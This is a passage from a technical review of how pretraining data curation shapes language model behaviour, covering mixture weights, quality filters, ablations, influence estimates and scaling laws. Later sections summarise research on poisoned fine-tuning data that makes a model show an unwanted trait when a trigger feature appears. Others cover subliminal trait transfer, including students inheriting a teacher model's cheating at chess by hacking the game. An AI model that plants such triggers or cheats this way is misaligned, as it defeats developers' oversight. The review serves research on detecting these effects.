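where the *p*s are the weights of the *m* domains and the other letters are constants fitted to the proxy runs. They then look for the weights with the lowest average predicted loss over 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering. The mix with the lowest prediction did not produce the best full-sized model. A mix held closer to the domains' natural proportions did better, presumably because the predictions contain errors that an unrestricted search exploits.

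A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the best mix of 64 domains needed only a third as many steps to match the final performance of one trained on their natural proportions. But a domain's weight depends partly on how much text is available, so it doesn't directly measure how useful that text is. When Chen and colleagues loosened the cap on repetition, weight shifted from literature to software development. Literature had received part of its weight only because there wasn't enough software text.

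### Weights that change during training

Research in 2026 has reduced the compute needed for regression and allowed the weights to change during a run. *LinMix* (2026) still fits a regression to a set of proxy models. *RegMix-D* (2026) also records how each proxy's loss changes over time, and uses these records either to schedule the weights before training or to adjust them as the full-sized model trains. With 128 proxy models, it beat the original RegMix with 512.

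*DAiSy* (Fan and Jaggi, 2026) chooses individual documents instead of domain weights. It starts with a target, such as a set of benchmark questions or educational web pages. A document is useful if training on it would change the model's parameters in a direction that also lowers the loss on the target. Calculating this for every candidate would take a lot of computation, so a linear model estimates it from the document's embedding. At each step, *DAiSy* scores 2 to 64 times as much text as it needs, trains on the top-scoring documents, and uses them to update the linear model. The procedure adds about 5.6% to the training computation.

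At 124 million and 720 million parameters, models trained this way did better than models trained on random documents or on documents chosen by several earlier methods. *Olmix*, *RegMix-D* and *DAiSy* compare their methods with different alternatives, so their results don't show which of the three methods is best.

A developer who uses a method like *DAiSy* has no single recipe to report, because the mix depends partly on the state of the model at each step. Even if the developer published the target and the code, someone would need a log of the chosen documents to know what the model trained on.

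### Filters also change the mix

Choosing a quality filter also changes the mix of training data, even for developers who use only web text and never set mixture weights. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 topics, such as health or games, and separately into 24 formats, such as tutorials or comment sections. They then examined what two common filters selected. The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters both increased the share of science, health, history and politics, as well as tutorials and academic writing. FineWeb-Edu changed the topic mix more than DCLM, which kept much more entertainment, games and creative writing.

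They then tested how much of each filter's benefit came from this change of mix. For each filter, they built a second dataset with the same proportions of topics and formats, but picked the pages within each group at random. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 29 billion tokens of each dataset. The table gives the average score on nine benchmarks and the perplexity (lower is better) on held-out web text.

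| Training data | Average score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered by quality | 51.6 | 12.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 54.2 | 14.7 |
| Random pages in FineWeb-Edu's proportions | 53.8 | 12.9 |
| DCLM filter | 55.1 | 14.0 |
| Random pages in DCLM's proportions | 52.8 | 12.5 |

Changing the mix alone achieved 84% of FineWeb-Edu's gain but only 35% of DCLM's. Most of the educational filter's benefit therefore seems to come from its choice of subjects and formats rather than from picking better pages within them. Random pages in FineWeb-Edu's proportions gave nearly the same benchmark score as the filter but hurt the model's ability to predict ordinary web text much less. This difference in perplexity shows that filtering also changes the text in other ways.

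The best mix also depends on the benchmark. Wettig and colleagues used a version of RegMix to find the best weights for two benchmarks. For MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, it greatly increased the share of science and technology. For HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, it increased the shares of tutorials, home and hobbies, and fashion and beauty. Models trained with weights chosen for both tests, and no quality filter, scored 54.6 on average, slightly above FineWeb-Edu. Adding the FineWeb-Edu filter raised the score to 56.2.

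The same filtering method can change the topic mix differently in different languages. Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025), in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, built a Romanian filter with FineWeb-Edu's rating scale. Food and dining made up a similar share of the Romanian and English web text before filtering, but the Romanian filter increased that share while the English one reduced it. The Romanian filter improved scores on translated versions of MMLU and HellaSwag, so developers who checked only those scores would have missed the difference.

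### When a small source teaches nothing

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that when a source's weight is halved, a model may learn almost nothing from it, rather than about half as much. They invented people with a birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject and employer, and wrote short biographies of them with varied wording. They mixed the biographies into FineWeb-Edu at different weights, trained each model on 32 billion tokens and asked it to complete sentences about the people.

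A 70-million-parameter model trained with 320,000 biographies recalled almost nothing at mixture weights up to 25%, and its accuracy rose steadily only above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model trained with 1.28 million biographies was near zero at a weight of 30% but reached 80% accuracy at 40%. Larger models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, showed similar jumps.

Longer training barely helped below the threshold. At a weight of 20%, the smaller model's accuracy stayed near zero even after 512 billion tokens of training, during which each biography appeared about 3,000 times. As in *Hubble*, both a text's share of the corpus and its number of appearances mattered.

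Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by a model's limited capacity. They assume that loss on web text falls with capacity *M* as A × M^(−α), plus a constant. One more unit of capacity then lowers that loss by about αA × M^(−α−1). Let *r* be the weight of the biographies and *p* the frequency of each fact within them. Using capacity for the facts lowers the model's total loss more than using it for web text only if

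r × p > (1 − r) × αA × M^(−α−1)

Below this point, a model that minimises its total loss uses all its capacity for web text. All the biographies appear equally often, so they become worth learning at the same point and the jump is abrupt. The right-hand side shrinks as the model grows, so a larger model can learn rarer facts. In a test with biographies of different frequencies, the threshold frequency was proportional to M^-1.15, close to the predicted M^-1.28. On the measured trend, a model with ten times the parameters can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

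One counterintuitive remedy is to delete part of the source, so that each remaining fact appears more often at the same weight. In one experiment, a 410-million-parameter model recalled almost none of the 1.28 million biographies, but its accuracy rose to 37% when half were kept and to 40% when 56% were kept. At 62.5%, it fell back to near zero. Similarly, adding short summaries of the key facts to a set of real Wikipedia biographies helped the model learn up to 20 times as many facts, with the total weight unchanged at 10%.

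The exact thresholds don't apply to real corpora. Few developers would give 30% of a training run to one set of biographies, and the models were small relative to the number of facts. A real encyclopedia also mixes famous and obscure facts, each with its own threshold, so accuracy would rise more gradually as the encyclopedia's weight increased. Gu and colleagues did find signs of the same pattern in Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. Within each family, larger models could answer questions about less popular subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views.

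A small weight can be enough when many documents teach the same thing. Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI, which made up only about 1% of the tokens but greatly changed the model's answers. This is probably because millions of documents illustrated one way of behaving, while the biographies contained more than a million unrelated facts.

Thresholds also create a problem for choosing weights with proxy models. A 30-million-parameter proxy may learn nothing from a specialist source that would help a much larger model, and the regression would then give that source too little weight. The high correlation in *Olmix* doesn't rule this out, because it was measured on an average over 52 tasks, with target models of only 1 billion parameters.

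### Removing one source at a time

To test the value of whole sources, Longpre and colleagues grouped the Pile's sources into nine domains and trained models that each left out one domain. They fine-tuned the models identically and tested each on 27 sets of questions. The table shows the change in results relative to a model trained on the whole Pile.

| Domain removed | Share of the Pile | All questions | Academic questions |
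|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8% | −5.9% |
| Books | 7% | −2.7% | −1.6% |
| OpenWebText | 7% | −1.4% | +0.6% |
| Biomedical papers | 15% | −1.2% | −1.5% |
| Legal texts | 9% | −0.6% | +0.8% |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3% | +0.9% |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1% | +1.2% |
| Academic papers | 13% | +0.2% | +2.2% |
| Social media and chat | 1% | +0.4% | +3.5% |

A domain's size did not reliably predict its effect. Removing books hurt performance far more than removing code and mathematics, which took up nearly three times as much of the corpus. A domain's subject didn't always predict its effect either. Removing biomedical papers lowered scores on biomedical questions by 5.8%, as expected, but scores on academic questions fell when Common Crawl was removed and not when academic papers were. Longpre and colleagues suggest that web pages and books cover so many topics that they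 include much of the same academic information.

The smaller differences are unreliable. Removing social media and chat, about 1% of the Pile, changed scores on individual types of question by as much as 3.7% in either direction. Most of that is probably noise, since the researchers trained only one model for each domain. The results therefore don't show that academic papers make models worse at academic questions. The losses from removing Common Crawl are more convincing because scores fell on every type of question.

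The sources that helped most with question answering also contributed to toxic output. Removing books reduced toxic output by 6.2% and removing OpenWebText reduced it by 5.2%, but each removal also made the model slightly worse at detecting toxic text. Removing Wikipedia increased toxic output by 4.2%, which may be partly because the model then saw proportionally more of every other source.

The age of the pretraining text also affects how well a model performs. Longpre and colleagues trained models on versions of C4 from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then fine-tuned and tested them on news, tweets and scientific papers from various years. Scores fell by about 0.4 points on average for each year between the pretraining text and the test data, even when the fine-tuning data came from the same year as the test. Newer text wasn't always better, since the 2022 model did worse than older ones on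 tests from the Obama years. The gap in years had almost no effect on much smaller models, with 20 million parameters, so experiments on small proxy models might not reveal it.

### Blending two filtered corpora

Ben Allal and colleagues compared FineWeb-Edu with DCLM-Baseline, then tried blending them. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens of each version. The averages in the last row are calculated from their scores.

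| Test | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | 60% FineWeb-Edu, 40% DCLM | 40% FineWeb-Edu, 60% DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 37.5 | 35.5 | 37.0 | 36.5 |
| ARC | 57.5 | 53.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 41.9 | 40.8 | 41.9 | 39.0 |
| HellaSwag | 60.1 | 62.3 | 62.2 | 61.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 36.2 | 40.1 | 38.5 | 39.9 |
| PIQA | 76.2 | 76.9 | 76.4 | 75.7 |
| Average | 51.6 | 51.5 | 52.0 | 51.0 |

FineWeb-Edu and DCLM gave almost the same average results, but FineWeb-Edu was better for school and academic knowledge and DCLM for everyday common sense. This agrees with what Wettig and colleagues found about the topics and formats in each corpus.

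The team chose the 60/40 blend because it kept most of the strengths of both corpora, but the evidence that it is better overall is weak. It beat both corpora on average, but only by about half a point, and the 40/60 blend did worse than either. If blending had a smooth effect, the two blends should have done about equally well, so much of the difference could be noise. FineWeb-Edu also has only 1.3 trillion tokens, compared with DCLM's 3.8 trillion. In a run long enough to use both corpora fully, the 60/40 blend would repeat each FineWeb-Edu page more than four times as often as each DCLM page.

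### Does code improve reasoning?

Developers have differed widely on how much code to include in pretraining data. Longpre and colleagues list 5% for Google's PaLM, 13% for the open model GPT-J and 40% for CodeGen, a model designed for programming. Many now expect code to help with tasks other than programming. A 2024 study by Aryabumi and colleagues, cited by Ben Allal and colleagues, found that including code in pretraining also improved reasoning in ordinary language and knowledge of the world.

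The Pile experiment offers little support for this, but it was a poor test. Removing code and mathematics hardly changed the overall question-answering score. It lowered scores on common-sense questions by 5.8%, but so did removing OpenWebText, and removing biomedical papers lowered them by 5.9%. The questions required neither programming nor long chains of reasoning, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit. It also removed code and mathematics together, not separately. To find the best share of code, researchers would need to vary only that share, try several values, and test reasoning directly.

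### Political content

Mixture weights may also affect the political views that models express. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used language models to label samples of English documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They examined the training data of three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and two sets of post-training data for Olmo 3.

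| Dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3, main pretraining) | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3, late pretraining) | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2.3 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | 4.5% | 1.8% | 2.6 |
| Olmo 3 example answers | 2.3% | 0.4% | 6.3 |
| Olmo 3 pairs of better and worse answers | 1.9% | 0.4% | 4.5 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The true ratios may be higher, because in tests on news articles the labelling method missed 41% of left-leaning documents but only 25% of right-leaning ones. A separate count based on the known leanings of news outlets also showed more left-leaning than right-leaning content in the three pretraining datasets it covered.

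The researchers then compared the data with the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. They measured the data's stance on a policy by subtracting the number of documents opposing it from the number supporting it, then dividing by the total of the two. To measure the models' stances, they used 239 statements from European voting guides, such as one proposing free childcare for at least three days a week, and collected 2,160 answers to each. The stances in the data and in the answers had an average correlation of 0.88.

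Ceron and colleagues say that this doesn't establish cause. The stances in the four pretraining datasets also had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model's answers would probably have matched another model's training data nearly as well as its own. Each correlation is based on only eight issues. A better test would be to train models on corpora with clearly different political mixes.

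The researchers suggest that curation has little effect on a corpus's overall political direction, since all the datasets lean the same way. But they compared only finished datasets, so they couldn't tell whether filters increased or reduced the imbalance.

Research on government-controlled media provides stronger evidence that political text can influence models. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues combined six studies. They first documented state-coordinated media in open training data, then ran pretraining experiments, which can test cause directly, and audited commercial models. Those models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than they gave to the same questions in English. A likely reason is that state media make up a larger share of the Chinese text that models train on. Text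 that makes up a small share of the whole corpus can therefore have a large effect if it is a large share of the text in one language or on one subject.

### Sources can change each other's effects

Removing one source at a time measures that source's effect only in combination with the others. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in fine-tuning. Some "poisoned" data, meant to give a model an unwanted trait, had little effect alone. When the researchers added clean examples of the same kind, the model developed the trait, but mainly when a prompt contained a feature found only in the poisoned examples. In several experiments, adding more clean data strengthened the effect.

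Their explanation is that the clean examples provide a contrast. When every example has both the feature and the trait, training doesn't push the model to connect the two. Once the model also trains on similar examples with neither, the feature becomes the best predictor of the trait. Unrelated clean data did not have this effect on its own.

These experiments show that a source can seem harmless when tested alone and still change a model's behaviour as part of a mix. They used small models and fine-tuning, so they don't show how often such interactions happen in pretraining, where the data are far more varied. The regression in *Olmix* can't represent this kind of interaction. It gives each domain one fixed coefficient per task, so if moving weight from one domain to another improves the predicted result in one mix, it does so in every mix.

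## Can a behaviour be traced back to a curation choice?

If users find that a released model misinterprets a dialect or gives arguments for only one side of an issue, the developer can use several methods to look for a cause in the training data. Each can be used to answer a different question.

| Method | What it can tell the developer | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with one choice changed | Whether the choice caused the behaviour | At least two training runs, usually many more |
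| Influence estimates | Which training documents moved an output | The model and its training text |
| Text search | Which training documents contain the same wording | An index of the training text |
| Forecasting | What behaviour a dataset might cause | The dataset and a model that has not yet trained on it |

Retraining the model with different data is the only direct test of whether a curation choice caused a behaviour, and the result applies only to the change the developer made. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that deleting a document, slightly changing its weight and replacing the whole mixture are different experiments, and that an estimate for one does not carry over to the others. A filter changes millions of documents at once, so evidence about single documents is a weak guide to its effect.

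### Searching for matching text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the full training data of the Allen Institute's open models. For the largest model covered, the data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data. The tool uses a suffix array, a sorted index that can also find repeated passages for deduplication. From each position in a model's answer, it looks up the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training data. It keeps the longest and most unusual runs, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by the keywords they share with the conversation. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds.

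In one example, a model solved a competition mathematics problem, and the tool found a line of the model's calculation word for word in the post-training data. Liu and colleagues warn that such matches don't show what caused an answer. The model might have written the same line without training on that document.

The tool can also miss a real source whose wording differs from the model's output. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables. It did well on snippets of 7 tokens but much worse than a rival method on snippets longer than 15 tokens, because every renamed variable interrupts the match.

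### Estimating a document's influence

Influence functions estimate how a model's loss on some output would change if it had trained without a given document. Retraining once per document would answer this directly, but a corpus has billions of documents. The estimate uses the finished model instead:

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training document, q is the output to explain, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss on each. If the two gradients point the same way, training on z made q more likely, so z gets a high score. H, the Hessian, corrects for how sharply the loss curves in different directions. For a model with a billion parameters, H has 10^18 entries, so every practical method approximates it. *TiKMiX* (2025) notes that Anthropic researchers had applied one approximation to models with 50 billion parameters by 2023.

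Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether high-scoring text has the property that matters. They trained one model on data that included sentences with a particular grammatical construction or fact, and another on the same data with every such sentence they could find removed. If only the first model got a test item right, the removed sentences were probably responsible, and a good method should rank them highly.

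The results depended on what the researchers were looking for. For phrases like "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the construction. For reflexives such as "himself", the best figure was 30% in the largest model, while a keyword search scored 100%. Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts, the best figure was 35%. With one of the better methods, only 19% of the top sentences for a fact such as Paris being the capital of France mentioned both places, and 66% mentioned just one. These were small models, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, but the sentences that most influence a model's output on a fact clearly can't be assumed to be sources for it.

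Scores also vary between training runs. *f-INE* (2025) found large differences when only the order of the data changed. One example scored high when it came early in training and much lower when it came later. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that attribution should predict the whole range of outcomes, because one dataset can produce many different models.

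Removing documents by influence score can also work poorly. Matlin and colleagues review *IF-GUIDE* (2025), which used influence scores to reduce toxic output. Dropping the top-scoring 10% of documents cut toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half the documents cut it by 33% but raised perplexity on ordinary text by 21%. The scores partly reflected common function words and isolated words in harmless documents. Using a more selective score to choose about 2% of tokens, then suppressing them during training, reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10.

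### Text that is not there

Text search and influence scores cover only the documents a model trained on, so they miss the documents a filter removed. In African American Language (AAL), "he be working" means that he works regularly, not that he is working now. If a model gets this wrong, a text search on its answer might return grammar pages with similar wording, and influence scores might point to documents that treat "be" as a mistake. Neither method would find the AAL posts that a blocklist had removed, because those posts are not in the index and have no score.

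As with the counts of documents by region, a developer can't tell whether a filter caused a missing topic or viewpoint. If a model gives only the arguments against rent control, a search of the training data will find articles that make those arguments, but it won't show whether a filter removed articles that answered them.

If the developer kept the rejected text, they can count how often the construction occurs in it and see which filter removed it. They can also calculate influence scores for the rejected documents, since the formula needs only a document's gradient. Each score gives a rough estimate of the effect of adding one document, but the scores are less reliable for estimating the effect of restoring millions.

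Finding the missing text still doesn't prove that its absence caused the behaviour. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which models learned phrases like "a beautiful five days" from related constructions, even after researchers had removed every example of such phrases. In their own test on facts, a model trained on Wikipedia answered 20.5% of questions correctly, and one trained without the supporting sentences answered 17.3%. The filtered model failed on 261 questions that the full model got right, so for the scores to be this close, it must have correctly answered about 160 that the full model got wrong. Removing sentences about Warsaw, for example, could help a model choose Prague as the Czech capital because Warsaw no longer competes with it, but someone who read only the removed sentences would be unlikely to predict this.

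### What an ablation costs

Retraining models with and without the missing text can show how its absence affects behaviour, but this can take many runs. Testing every combination of five yes-or-no choices, such as whether to use a blocklist or deduplicate across snapshots, would take 2⁵ = 32 runs.

Each combination also needs repeating, because scores vary with the random seed, which sets the model's starting parameters and the order of its data. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the developer trains four models per version, the standard error of the difference between two versions is

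0.5 × √(1/4 + 1/4) ≈ 0.35

A true effect of one point is then 2.8 standard errors, which a standard significance test would detect about two times in three. Detecting a half-point effect as reliably would take 16 runs per version.

The experimental design also matters. The third column of the table gives the standard error on the effect of one curation choice, averaged over the settings of the other choices where the design varies them.

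| Design | Training runs | Standard error | Shows whether choices interact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline plus five single changes, four runs each | 24 | 0.35 | No |
| All 32 combinations, one run each | 32 | 0.18 | Yes |
| All 32 combinations, four runs each | 128 | 0.09 | Yes |

Running every combination of five on/off choices once uses the runs efficiently, since all 32 contribute to the estimate for each choice, 16 with it switched on and 16 with it switched off. It also shows whether choices interact, such as whether a blocklist does more damage when applied after a quality classifier. But each extra choice doubles the number of runs, and most real choices are thresholds with many possible values.

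A standard deviation of half a point may also be optimistic. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) found standard deviations of up to 2 points on most tests between runs of billion-parameter models trained on some corpora. With a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a one-point effect as reliably as in the example above would take 64 runs per version. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.1 for an average over ten tests, but its three runs shared the first 90% of their training, so this figure probably understates the variation.

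Developers can estimate noise with less compute by comparing saved versions of a model from a single training run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with one billion parameters each, ten with different starting parameters and ten with different data orders. The tests whose scores varied most between these models were also the ones whose scores varied most between saved versions near the end of a single run. A developer with only one run can therefore identify the tests on which a small difference means little.

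*Hubble* needed fewer training runs because it randomly varied how many times each of hundreds of texts appeared in one model's training data, but a filter changes the whole corpus at once. Even small retraining checks can take a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used about 5,700 GPU-hours to test its influence estimates this way.

### Do small models predict large ones?

Developers use less compute by running their ablations on small models. To test how well this works, Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. The corpora included C4, FineWeb-Edu and versions of Dolma and DCLM-Baseline with different filters or sources. The project used about 820,000 hours of high-end processor time.

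One study tested whether small models can be used to predict which of two corpora will produce the better billion-parameter model. Rankings from models with 150 million parameters were right for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. That means about 60 wrong decisions among the 300 possible pairs, though many of these probably involve corpora so similar that choosing the worse one makes little difference. Eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes did no better for the same amount of computation.

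Some abilities were much easier to predict than others. ARC Easy gave useful rankings at very small scales, while the reading test BoolQ was barely predictable even near full scale. Two programming tests were too hard to show any differences between small models, but became about 80% predictable when the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. The same change did not help on two mathematics tests. Heineman and colleagues explain much of the variation by a test's signal-to-noise ratio, which is how far apart the test places different models divided by how much its scores fluctuate during training. Across tests, this ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with the share of correct decisions.

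*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) also gives fairly encouraging evidence. It compared losses for models of 57 million and 760 million parameters trained on ten datasets. The losses generally rose and fell together, even on tests where the small models' answers were no better than chance. With still smaller models, the agreement weakened on two question-answering sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

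Training settings can reverse the ranking of two datasets even at one model size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained 125-million-parameter models on a DCLM corpus and a more strictly deduplicated version. The original did better at one learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one. Large runs use settings tuned to their data, so a comparison at one fixed setting may pick the wrong corpus. They propose training the small models at a very low learning rate. The change in loss at each step then depends mainly on how well the training data's gradient aligns with the test data's, and the curvature effects that can reverse a ranking become negligible. Across 23 data recipes, this raised the rank correlation between the small models and tuned billion-parameter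 models to above 0.95.

### When the curves cross

A ranking can hold at one billion parameters and still fail at a hundred billion. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained over 2,000 models, with up to 8 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, on 23 versions of Common Crawl. Fourteen versions used filters or deduplication, and nine contained text that a language model had rewritten. For each version, they fitted the usual scaling law:

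loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and tokens. Curation changed both the exponents α and β and the coefficients A and B. A version with a higher exponent usually had a higher coefficient too, so it started out worse but improved faster.

An invented example shows how this reverses a ranking. Suppose the data term is 400/D^0.20 for one corpus and 100/D^0.15 for another. At 10 billion tokens the terms are 4.0 and 3.2, so the second corpus is better. The terms are equal at about a trillion tokens. At 100 trillion they are 0.63 and 0.79, so the first corpus is better.

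Ardalani and colleagues found many such crossings in their fitted curves and recommend testing curation close to the intended scale. Magnusson and colleagues' results suggest that crossings seldom matter between 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The two findings are compatible because crossings matter more over a wider range of scales. Mohri and colleagues found another crossing, in which unfiltered text eventually overtakes filtered text.

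The projections may be unreliable. Exact deduplication removed 17% of the text but was projected to make training 100 times as efficient at large scale. The fitted floor E for that corpus was 0.05, which would mean that a large enough model could predict each token with about 95% probability. That is implausible for human writing, so the curve is probably wrong somewhere beyond the range of the experiments.

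### Rankings and side effects

Agreement on benchmarks also doesn't show that side effects can be predicted from small models. The main results in *DataDecide* come from ten multiple-choice tests, and Ardalani and colleagues measured only loss. Neither study tested whether a small model can be used to predict how a corpus will affect memorization, toxic output or the handling of dialects in a larger one.

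A small model may not show a problem that appears in a larger one, because larger models memorize a text from fewer copies, can learn rarer facts and suffer more from outdated pretraining text. Two corpora could therefore keep the same benchmark ranking at every model size while the gap in memorization between models trained on them grows.

Some side effects carry over between model sizes. In *IF-GUIDE*, a 160-million-parameter model was about as good as a billion-parameter one at choosing which toxic tokens to suppress, regardless of which model was then trained on the data. A developer would need to run this kind of check separately for each side effect.

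### Traits that the text does not show

Even a full copy of the training text may not reveal what a model learned from it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers.
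2. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

Students can also pick up traits more complex than a simple preference. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher model more likely to cheat at chess by hacking the game program. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Another teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names, although the student's training data contained neither French nor names.

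The effect depends on several conditions:

- **Related models.** Cloud and colleagues' owl preference passed between models built from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites later work in which traits did pass between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects.
- **The training method.** Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters fixed. Transfer was strongest at an intermediate size of add-on and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Dubiński and colleagues' students also used LoRA.
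- **Matching instructions.** After training on one teacher's lists, a Qwen model named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same standing instructions as the training. Without those instructions, the figure was 12.9%, close to the original 8.9%.
- **A few revealing tokens.** *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a finding by Schrodi and colleagues that transfer depends mostly on rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Leaving those positions out of training removed most of the effect.

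Ordinary pretraining doesn't meet the first two conditions, because it starts from random parameters and adjusts all of them. The risk is more plausible when a developer fine-tunes a model on text generated by a closely related model. In that case, knowing which model produced the text may explain the resulting behaviour better than knowing what the text says.

Selecting existing text may also pass on a model's traits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* describes a method that picks existing examples by how well they agree with a teacher that has the trait, without generating new text. Many quality filters also select text using a language model's judgements, though this doesn't show that they pass on traits in the same way. Testing a student only for the teacher's own trait would not be enough, because the student may change in other ways. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*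 (2026), a teacher's preference for one colour sometimes increased a student's preference for a different colour more than its preference for the teacher's colour.

### Forecasting behaviour before training

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried keyword searches and GPT-4o in *From Data to Behavior*, but neither could identify the hidden preferences in such datasets. They proposed a method for predicting a dataset's unintended effects before training, a task they named Data2Behavior. They run the dataset through a model that hasn't been trained on it, take the model's activations at the end of each example, and average them. They then add this average, multiplied by a strength α, to the model's activations while it answers test questions. If the answers shift, training on the dataset may cause a similar shift.

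The table shows how often a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model named each target as its favourite. The datasets contained no visible reference to the targets.

| Target | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The Reagan forecast had the right direction but missed the size of the change, and the New York forecast had the wrong direction. The researchers also tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. A developer couldn't choose α this way without already knowing the outcome, so a fair test would fix it in advance.

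The method took about a fifth as much computing time as fine-tuning, so it could be a useful warning system if it were more accurate. But the biased datasets consisted entirely of examples meant to carry the bias, which a real corpus would dilute. The method also needs a model that already works, so it can't forecast the effect of a filter on a model trained from scratch.

### What post-training hides

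Post-training can hide what pretraining caused. For example, a model that refuses to answer a question may still have the knowledge. Matlin and colleagues make a similar point about unlearning, which is meant to make a finished model forget something. The suppressed behaviour can return after training on separate facts, so unlearning a set of documents is a poor substitute for retraining without them.

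Post-training can also reverse the apparent effect of a corpus, as it did in Li, Chen and colleagues' experiment with 4chan posts. Someone who tested only the finished models would conclude that the posts had made the model more polite, and would miss that this depended on post-training.

Some behaviours come from post-training. Post-training text makes up only about 0.03% of the tokens in the corpus that OLMoTrace searches, but it includes the line of mathematics that matched the model's answer. The cause may also be absent from the training text. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge model passed a hidden trait to a student model just by scoring the student's own answers, though the student never trained on anything the judge had written.

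Saved versions of a model can help separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. If a behaviour is already present at the end of pretraining, post-training didn't create it. If it appears only later, post-training may have added it or brought out something the model had already learned. To tell these apart, a developer could give the same post-training to models pretrained on two different corpora, as Tice and colleagues did in their work on documents about AI. Any difference that remains, beyond ordinary noise between runs, must come from the pretraining data.

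## What do developers disclose, and what does the law require?

Outsiders can use retraining, influence estimates and text searches only if the developer publishes the training data or describes it closely enough for them to rebuild it. Few developers of leading models do either. The European Union and California now require a public summary of training data, but their rules cover where the text came from far more than how the developer curated it.

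### Documentation templates

Researchers proposed standard formats for this information before large language models became commercial products. Data statements, introduced in 2018, cover why the compilers of a dataset chose its texts, which varieties of language the texts use and what kinds of people wrote them. Model cards, introduced in 2019, describe a finished model and include a section on training data, but a developer who can't share details may give only a minimal description.

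*Datasheets for Datasets*, which Gebru and colleagues published in 2021, comes closest to covering curation. Its questions include how the creators cleaned the data, whether they kept the raw version, whether the software they used is available and whether the data contain redundancies. Full answers would give outsiders much of what they need to study a filter. But none of the three formats has a field for mixture weights or for the share of text a filter kept.

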